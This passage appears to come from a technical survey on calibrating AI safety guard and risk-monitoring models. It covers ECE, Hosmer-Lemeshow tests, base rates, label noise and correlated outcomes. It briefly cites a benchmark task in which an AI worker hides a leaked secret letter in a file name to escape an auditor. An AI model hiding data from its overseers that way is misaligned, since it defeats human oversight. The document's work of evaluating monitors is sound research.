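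Liu and colleagues had more success on jailbreak prompts with contextual calibration, which runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and uses the result to correct the guard's bias towards one label. Llama Guard 2, for example, gave a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe. The correction reduced the average ECE on jailbreak prompts from 0.51 to 0.44, which is still very poor. On ordinary prompts, the correction raised WildGuard's average ECE from 0.144 to 0.241.

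The best-known result from this experiment may be wrong. Liu and colleagues report that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349 on the jailbreak prompts, and present this as evidence that an accurate guard model can be badly calibrated. But an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 0.215 of the ECE would have to come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

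WildGuard had the opposite problem on other data. Temperature scaling made its scores less extreme and reduced the ECE slightly, to 0.343. If the guard had been badly underconfident, this should have raised the ECE. An ECE of 0.349 would better fit a very confident guard that was wrong about a third of the time. The two figures probably don't describe the same set of verdicts.

More recent guards have similar trouble with formats they weren't trained on. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on records of AI agents using tools and on cases where the guard has to apply a policy written by the operator. Every guard had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 0.6B was well calibrated on ordinary prompts and responses, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09, but its ECE on the agent records was 0.49.

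Pham and colleagues trained a new version of this guard on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats. During training, they penalised the guard if its confidence in one format was higher than the probability it gave the correct label in the others, with a smaller penalty for too little confidence. The average ECE on the three benchmarks was 0.079, compared with 0.30 without the penalty and 0.185 with temperature scaling instead. Because the training data included agent records, the test shows that the method can cope with new layouts and policies, but not whether it can cope with wholly new kinds of harm.

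In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied the problem from the point of view of Microsoft, an operator that often can't read its users' prompts. They trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn for testing. The best ECE was 0.206. Assuming every verdict was correct gave an ECE of 0.31 to 0.42, which equals the guards' error rate. The predictions ranked verdicts fairly well, but Faulkner and colleagues advise against treating them as estimates of accuracy in production.

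### Different results for the same guard

Different teams have measured very different ECEs for the same guard on the same benchmark:

| Guard | Benchmark | ECE | ECE in Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | 0.139 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.071 |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 0.139 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.077 |
| WildGuard | OpenAI Moderation | 0.338 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.206 |
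| WildGuard | ToxicChat | 0.198 (Liu and colleagues) | 0.080 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | OpenAI Moderation | 0.045 (Pham and colleagues) | 0.288 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | ToxicChat | 0.063 (Pham and colleagues) | 0.155 |

Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance, given that OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 prompts and ToxicChat has 2,853. For Qwen3Guard, one likely cause is how each team handled its middle category, "controversial". Lek and colleagues ran the guard in its strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe. An HL test on OpenAI Moderation would certainly reject a guard with an ECE of 0.288. At an ECE of 0.045, the test's guaranteed power would be only about 70%, so the same guard might pass.

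The wording of the instruction also affects a model's error rates. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's false alarm rate on a benchmark of everyday moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%. A calibration result therefore applies to a model together with its prompt template and the rule for turning its output into a score. If any of these changes, the operator needs to test again.

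The text surrounding the judged passage can have a similar effect. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The responses stayed safe, but the rate of unsafe verdicts was higher with the unsafe prompts, by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. An operator should therefore test safe responses to unsafe requests separately.

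### Why ECE within one class is not calibration

Some of the published averages include datasets in which every text is harmful or every text is harmless. ECE on such a dataset doesn't measure calibration as defined here, because even a perfectly calibrated guard would have a high ECE.

Suppose a calibrated guard gives 100 texts a score of 0.8, so 80 of them are harmful. On the 80 harmful texts alone, the guard's verdict is always right but its confidence is 0.8, so it looks underconfident by 20 points. On the 20 harmless texts, its verdict is always wrong, so it looks overconfident by 80 points. The observed rate of harmful texts equals the score only when the two groups are combined. A useless guard that gave every text a score of 1 would have an ECE of 0 on the harmful texts.

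ECE within a class mostly reflects which kind of error a guard tends to make. Hu reports that Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. The model was confident that the harmful items were harmful, and nearly as confident that the benign ones were harmful too. The low ECE on harmful items shows only that confidence, although Hu describes the model as almost perfectly calibrated on them.

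Two of the seven prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used for their averages contain only harmful prompts, and including them affects which guard looks best. Without them, WildGuard's average ECE rises from 0.144 to 0.181, and a version of the Aegis guard has the lowest average, at 0.155. The original Llama Guard, which had the highest at 0.285, falls to 0.197. All six guards then lie between 0.155 and 0.207, so they differ much less than in the published averages.

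Lek and colleagues included one dataset that contains only harmless prompts. Without that dataset, LLaDA-Guard still ranks first, and its average falls from 0.088 to 0.077. WildGuard moves from third place to second, with an average of 0.088.

### When harm is rarer than on the benchmark

A guard that is calibrated on a balanced benchmark such as Safety-Flag will overstate the risk in ordinary traffic, where harmful texts may make up 1% or less. By Bayes' rule, a change in the base rate from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ multiplies the odds of harm at every score by the same factor:

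$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% divides the odds by 99, so a score of 0.9 in the earlier LLaDA-Guard example meant a probability of about 0.08.

| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | True probability at 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
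| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The earlier operator, who considers misses nine times as bad as false alarms, should block texts with at least a 10% true probability of being harmful. In traffic with 1% harmful texts, that corresponds to a raw score of about 0.92. An operator who used a raw cut-off of 0.1 would block texts with a true probability as low as about 0.1%.

ECE can be low despite this problem. Suppose an operator labels 10,000 texts from ordinary traffic. The guard gave 200 of them a score of 0.9, but only 17 of those are harmful. Its other scores are accurate. The 200 scores are too high by more than 80 percentage points, but they make up only 2% of the total, so the ECE is 0.016. The HL test would detect the error easily. Even if the highest of ten equal-sized groups combined these texts with 800 scored near 0.01, that group would add about 175 to the statistic.

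If most prompts in a dataset are harmless, a guard that gives most of them a score near 0 will have a low ECE even if its higher scores are badly wrong. This may be why the ECEs on ToxicChat look fairly good. Its prompts come from real users of an online chatbot, and only about 13% of them are toxic. LLaDA-Guard's ECE there was only 0.040, even though its conversion to a probability assumes a base rate of 50%.

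An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the scores by adding a constant to the log-odds. When the rate falls from 50% to 1%, the constant is −4.6. Platt scaling can make this correction, but temperature scaling can't. The correction assumes that harmful texts and harmless texts are each similar in traffic and on the benchmark. If they aren't, the operator needs labelled texts from the traffic.

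### Errors in the labels

All of these checks treat the benchmark's labels as correct. If labellers mark a fraction $e$ of harmful texts as harmless and the same fraction of harmless texts as harmful, a true rate of $p$ will appear as

$$p_{\text{obs}} = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

If labels are wrong 5% of the time, a true rate of 1% appears as 5.9% and a true rate of 99% appears as 94.1%, so a perfectly calibrated guard looks overconfident at both ends of the scale. A group of 100 texts with a correct score of 0.01 then adds about 30 to the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic on average, which is enough on its own for the test to reject calibration.

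Labeling errors can also distort the estimated base rate. If 1% of an operator's traffic is harmful, 5.9% will be labeled harmful, and only about one in six of those texts will actually be harmful.

Hu checked the labels in Safety-Flag by using two language models to relabel 150 items. The models' labels differed from the originals on about 5% and 7% of items. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, they differed on 16% and 20%, although the two models' labels nearly always matched each other. Some of these differences may reflect different views of what counts as harmful rather than mistakes, but they affect a calibration test in the same way.

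A symmetric label error rate of 5% can add at most 0.05 to the ECE of a calibrated guard. That is too little to explain the ECEs of 0.126 to 0.368 that Hu measured before recalibration, so most of that overconfidence is real. Label errors at that rate could, however, account for the 0.043 that Na measured before temperature scaling.

Recalibration doesn't remove the problem, because a temperature fitted to labels with 5% errors will pull a correct score of 0.99 down towards 0.94. The guard will then pass a test on labels with similar errors while being underconfident about which texts are truly harmful.

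An analyst who has estimated the label error rate $e$ can account for it by replacing each score $s$ with $e + (1-2e)s$ before running the HL test. If the guard fails with the original scores but passes with the adjusted ones, label errors are a plausible explanation. The best way to estimate $e$ is to have several careful labellers recheck a random sample, including texts on which the guard and the original label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct only the label errors that count against the guard.

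## How to test models that estimate risk

People can reread a text to check whether it is harmful, but they can't check a risk estimate that way. If a model gives an unfinished reply a 30% chance of turning out unsafe, the right answer is a probability, but observers see only whether the finished reply is safe. That single outcome reveals little about the probability. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers to each question and found that questions a model got wrong on one try had true success rates anywhere from 0 to 1.

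Some events can be repeated to measure their risk. For example, a chatbot can finish a reply many times from the same first ten tokens, and the share of unsafe endings approaches the true risk. Repeats make the measurement more precise, but they violate the Hosmer-Lemeshow (HL) test's assumption that outcomes are independent.

### What ProbGuard estimates

*ProbGuard* describes a model that estimates the probability that a partly written reply will end up unsafe, so that an operator can stop it early. At each step, the model takes as input the chatbot's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. To create targets, the researchers had the chatbot finish each partial reply 16 times, and a second model, CalibEval, classified each completed reply as safe or unsafe. The target was the fraction classified as unsafe, so 4 of 16 gave a target of 0.25.

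They evaluated ProbGuard in the same way, on 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets and with three chatbots. Their Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the share of unsafe endings. After ten tokens from the chatbot Qwen3-8B on the PKU dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.0141 and an ECE of 0.0249. The best of 13 baselines, a version of Qwen3Guard that monitors replies as they are written, had a Brier score of 0.1151 and an ECE of 0.0979. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and dataset and the lowest ECE in eight. The exception was Llama 3 on the SEval dataset, where a baseline called ShieldHead had an ECE of 0.094 and ProbGuard had 0.099.

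The comparison favours ProbGuard, because most of the baselines judge the text written so far instead of predicting how it will end. ProbGuard also learned from CalibEval, the same judge that supplied the test targets. These figures therefore measure how well ProbGuard predicts CalibEval's verdicts, including its mistakes, and CalibEval flags 5.8% of safe replies. The true risks depend on how the chatbot samples its tokens, so an operator who changes the sampling temperature needs to test again.

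### How much of the Brier score is noise

Even an estimator that knew every true risk would have a Brier score above zero, because 16 endings measure a risk imprecisely. If the true risk is $p$, the estimate is $q$ and the share of unsafe endings is $\tilde p$, then

$$E\left[(\tilde p - q)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{16}.$$

Yang and colleagues prove the version for single outcomes, in which the last term is $p(1-p)$.

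Another experiment in *ProbGuard* lets us estimate this noise. It compared risks measured from 16 endings with risks measured from 128 and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.071. If the 16 endings were among the 128, the average squared difference should be $p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{16}-\frac{1}{128}\right)$, so $p(1-p)$ must average about 0.092. The results for 8, 32 and 64 endings imply values between 0.083 and 0.090, which suggests that the smaller sets were indeed part of the 128.

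Sampling noise therefore accounts for about 0.0055 of the Brier score of 0.0141. The remaining 0.0085 or so is real error, equivalent to missing by about nine percentage points on a typical prompt. With only one ending per prompt, the noise would have been about 0.09, ten times the real error.

### Why repeated outcomes cause false alarms

With 16 endings for each of 1,000 prompts, an analyst has 16,000 outcomes, but running the HL test on all of them can make a calibrated estimator look miscalibrated. Suppose that half of the prompts with a score of 0.3 have a true risk of 0.1 and half have a true risk of 0.5, as in the earlier example with English and Bengali texts. The estimator is calibrated at that score. If the analyst draws prompts at random and observes one outcome for each, the number of unsafe outcomes has the binomial variance that the HL test assumes. With 16 outcomes for each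 prompt, the variance is larger, because a few extra high-risk prompts in the sample add many unsafe outcomes.

With $m$ outcomes per prompt, the variance is larger than the binomial value by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)}{s(1-s)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes of the same prompt, among prompts with the same score $s$. In the example, it is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. With a correlation of 0.2 and 16 outcomes per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so the HL statistic with ten groups averages 40 instead of 10. The test then has a 92% chance of rejecting an estimator that is calibrated on average.

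| Outcomes per prompt | Correlation | Design effect | False rejections with ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 86% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 92% |

Surjanovic and Loughin found the opposite effect on fitting data, where replicates make the test reject too rarely. Replicates in held-out data cause no problem if every individual risk is right, because $\rho$ is then zero.

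Correlations this large do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation that matters for the HL test would usually be lower, because a good score explains part of the difference between prompts. For ProbGuard on PKU, the error estimated above implies a correlation of about 0.09 and a design effect of 2.3, which is still enough for the ordinary test to reject a calibrated estimator about 63% of the time.

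### Correcting the test

The simplest remedy is to pick one outcome per prompt at random and discard the rest. The ordinary HL test is then valid, but the analyst loses information. If outcomes from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, 16,000 outcomes from 1,000 prompts carry as much information as 4,000 independent ones, and discarding the repeats leaves 1,000. At that correlation, no number of repeats can make 1,000 prompts more informative than 5,000 independent outcomes, so new prompts are usually a better use of the budget than more repeats.

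A cluster-robust variance lets the analyst keep every outcome. Let $r_i$ be the share of unsafe outcomes for prompt $i$ minus its score. The test statistic becomes

$$T = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in g} r_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in g} r_i^2},$$

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with $G$ degrees of freedom. The denominator uses the variation actually observed between prompts instead of the binomial formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same idea to calculate standard errors for benchmarks with related questions. If the outcomes in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the correction has no effect.

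Each group needs a reasonable number of prompts and some unsafe outcomes. If a group of 100 prompts with scores near 0.001 has no unsafe outcomes, every $r_i$ is about −0.001 and the group adds about 100 to $T$, even though this result is unsurprising.

The published ProbGuard results don't include this test, but they are enough to calculate a lower bound for $T$. If the test uses the same ten equal-width bands as the ECE, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality $T$ is at least $N \times \text{ECE}^2 / \text{Brier}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts.

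| Chatbot | Dataset | Brier score | ECE | $T$ at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.0141 | 0.0249 | 44 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.0215 | 0.0259 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | SEval | 0.0563 | 0.0539 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | PKU | 0.0227 | 0.0275 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuard | 0.0328 | 0.0466 | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | SEval | 0.0690 | 0.0989 | 142 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PKU | 0.0043 | 0.0070 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | WildGuard | 0.0117 | 0.0130 | 14 |
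| Gemma 2 9B | SEval | 0.0272 | 0.0347 | 44 |

The threshold is 18.31, so the test rejects calibration in seven of the nine cases. It might also reject the other two, because these values are only minimums. The p-values are rough if some bands hold few prompts, but most of the seven are far past the threshold. ProbGuard is thus much better calibrated than its competitors but still measurably miscalibrated. On PKU with Qwen3-8B, the observed ECE is 0.025, while chance alone would produce at most about 0.009 on average. Many operators could accept an average error of 2.5 percentage points. With only one ending per prompt, the HL test might have had as little as a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

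Analysts can also divide the ordinary HL statistic by an estimated design effect. They must estimate the correlation among prompts with similar scores. Correlation across all prompts also includes the differences in risk that the scores correctly predict, so using it would make the estimated design effect too large and the test would miss real errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns of the same problem with repeated verdicts from a model acting as a judge. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within each group and 5.35 when the groups were pooled.

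### Testing individual risks

Repeated outcomes can also show whether each individual risk is right, which the HL test can't do. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from X-rays a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. Every scan might be truly ambiguous, or half of the patients might clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. The model is calibrated in both cases, and the data look identical if each scan has only one doctor's opinion.

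An analyst can tell the two cases apart by getting a second independent opinion on each scan. The doctors will disagree half the time if every scan is ambiguous and never if every scan is clear-cut. In general, two outcomes with a score of $s$ should differ with probability $2s(1-s)(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them, so the rate of disagreement can be used to estimate $\rho$. With 1,000 prompts scored near 0.5 and two outcomes each, an analyst has about a 93% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, which means the scores typically miss the individual risks by 16 percentage points.

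With more repeats, the analyst can return to Pearson's chi-squared test. If $K_i$ of the $m$ outcomes for prompt $i$ are unsafe, the statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(K_i - m s_i)^2}{m s_i (1-s_i)}.$$

If every score equals the true risk, $X^2$ averages $N$. If the scores are right only on average, that average is larger by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. The variation that caused false alarms in the HL test is what the analyst wants to detect here. With 16 outcomes per prompt, many expected counts will be small, so simulating the p-value is safer.

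ProbGuard would fail this test on PKU. An estimator that gave every prompt its true risk would have a Brier score of about 0.0055, and with 1,000 prompts, chance could not plausibly raise that to ProbGuard's 0.0141. An operator who stops replies at an estimated risk of 10% should therefore expect some of the stopped replies to have true risks near zero, and some replies with estimates just below 10% to have true risks near 20%.

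A few outcomes per prompt aren't enough to recover the whole distribution of true risks. Even if every prompt had a risk of 0.5, the shares measured from 16 outcomes per prompt would have a standard deviation of 0.125. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that this kind of error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ outcomes per case, so halving it takes four times as many outcomes.

Many events, such as a patient's death, happen only once. For these events, an analyst can compare patients with similar inputs, as the le Cessie-van Houwelingen test does. In Ebrahim's simulations, that test detected an average error of one percentage point 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test.

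### Paraphrases and templates

Safety test sets often contain clusters even if each prompt appears only once. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that developers write many prompts from a few templates and then paraphrase them. If a guard model misjudges one version of a request, it will probably misjudge the others. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. If each template's prompts have similar scores, the HL test would falsely reject a calibrated model 86% of the time, as in the table above.

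The same remedies apply, with the template or family of paraphrases as the cluster. Paraphrases may have different scores and fall into different HL groups, so the gaps in different groups are correlated too. Keeping one prompt per family avoids this. Paraphrases aren't suitable as repeats for testing individual risks, because a new wording can change the true risk.

Published safety results often leave out the information needed for these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were judged worse than the refusal. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

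### Risks stated by language models

General-purpose language models can also give a risk estimate directly when prompted. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the request in a new conversation. The study used 300 requests, each in three wordings.

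Gondil reports an ECE of 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama 3.1 405B, but no formal test of calibration. The models nearly always refused a given request or nearly always complied, and at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so the three wordings provide little more information than one. Even if the three wordings counted as a single observation, an HL test with five groups would almost certainly reject calibration for Llama, because the noncentrality $\lambda$ would be at least 56 and 80% power requires about 13. For Sonnet 4.5, the lower bound on $\lambda$ is below 1, so a pass would be weak evidence of calibration.

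*Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate each AI agent's success rate on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' results. The ECE was low, between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, but two of the benchmarks covered only 20 and 23 agents, so ten HL groups would have contained about two agents each. Estimating an agent's success rate from those of similar agents is also easier than estimating the risk of something that has never happened.

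Older and smaller models, which were given less information, did worse. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B estimated risks on 31 datasets without examples. They ranked cases well, but their estimates were often too high or too low across the whole scale.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown risks by inventing cases whose true probabilities they could calculate. In one task, an auditor must decide whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by hiding it in a file name. The worker leaks the letter half the time, putting it at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and sees one of those letters at the right position. A leak would always produce this match, and a file name without a leak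 would produce it by chance 8/26 of the time, so the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26), or 0.765.

A comparison of 16 models used KL divergence to measure how far their stated probabilities were from the true ones. The divergence is zero only if the two always agree. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the audit. On a task about predicting peer-review decisions, the decision model Jev had a divergence of 0.203 after seeing 50 examples, about as bad as always stating 38% when the true risk is 10%. More examples didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence on that task rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50.

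Dai and colleagues also used sampled outcomes to estimate the largest calibration error in any subgroup. Like ECE, this estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried, even when the predictions were the true probabilities.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found that Jev's ECE was 0.034 on one set of moderation prompts and 0.183 on another. By the bound used earlier, $\lambda$ is at least 4 on the first set, so the HL test could easily fail to reject Jev there. On the second set $\lambda$ is at least 78, and the test would almost certainly reject it.

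Messoudi and Mansar then tested whether the risk among texts below a cut-off stays within a limit, which is a narrower question than calibration. They count the harmful texts below the cut-off and use a binomial test, accepting the cut-off only if so few would be unlikely at a risk equal to the limit. With a limit of 5% and their 10% error level, 100 texts below the cut-off can include at most one harmful text. When they set the cut-off equal to the limit, which would be safe with calibrated scores, the observed risk exceeded the limit in roughly half of the cases, compared with 7.8% when they used the binomial test. The binomial test also assumes independent outcomes, so paraphrases or repeated replies could make a cut-off look safer than it is.
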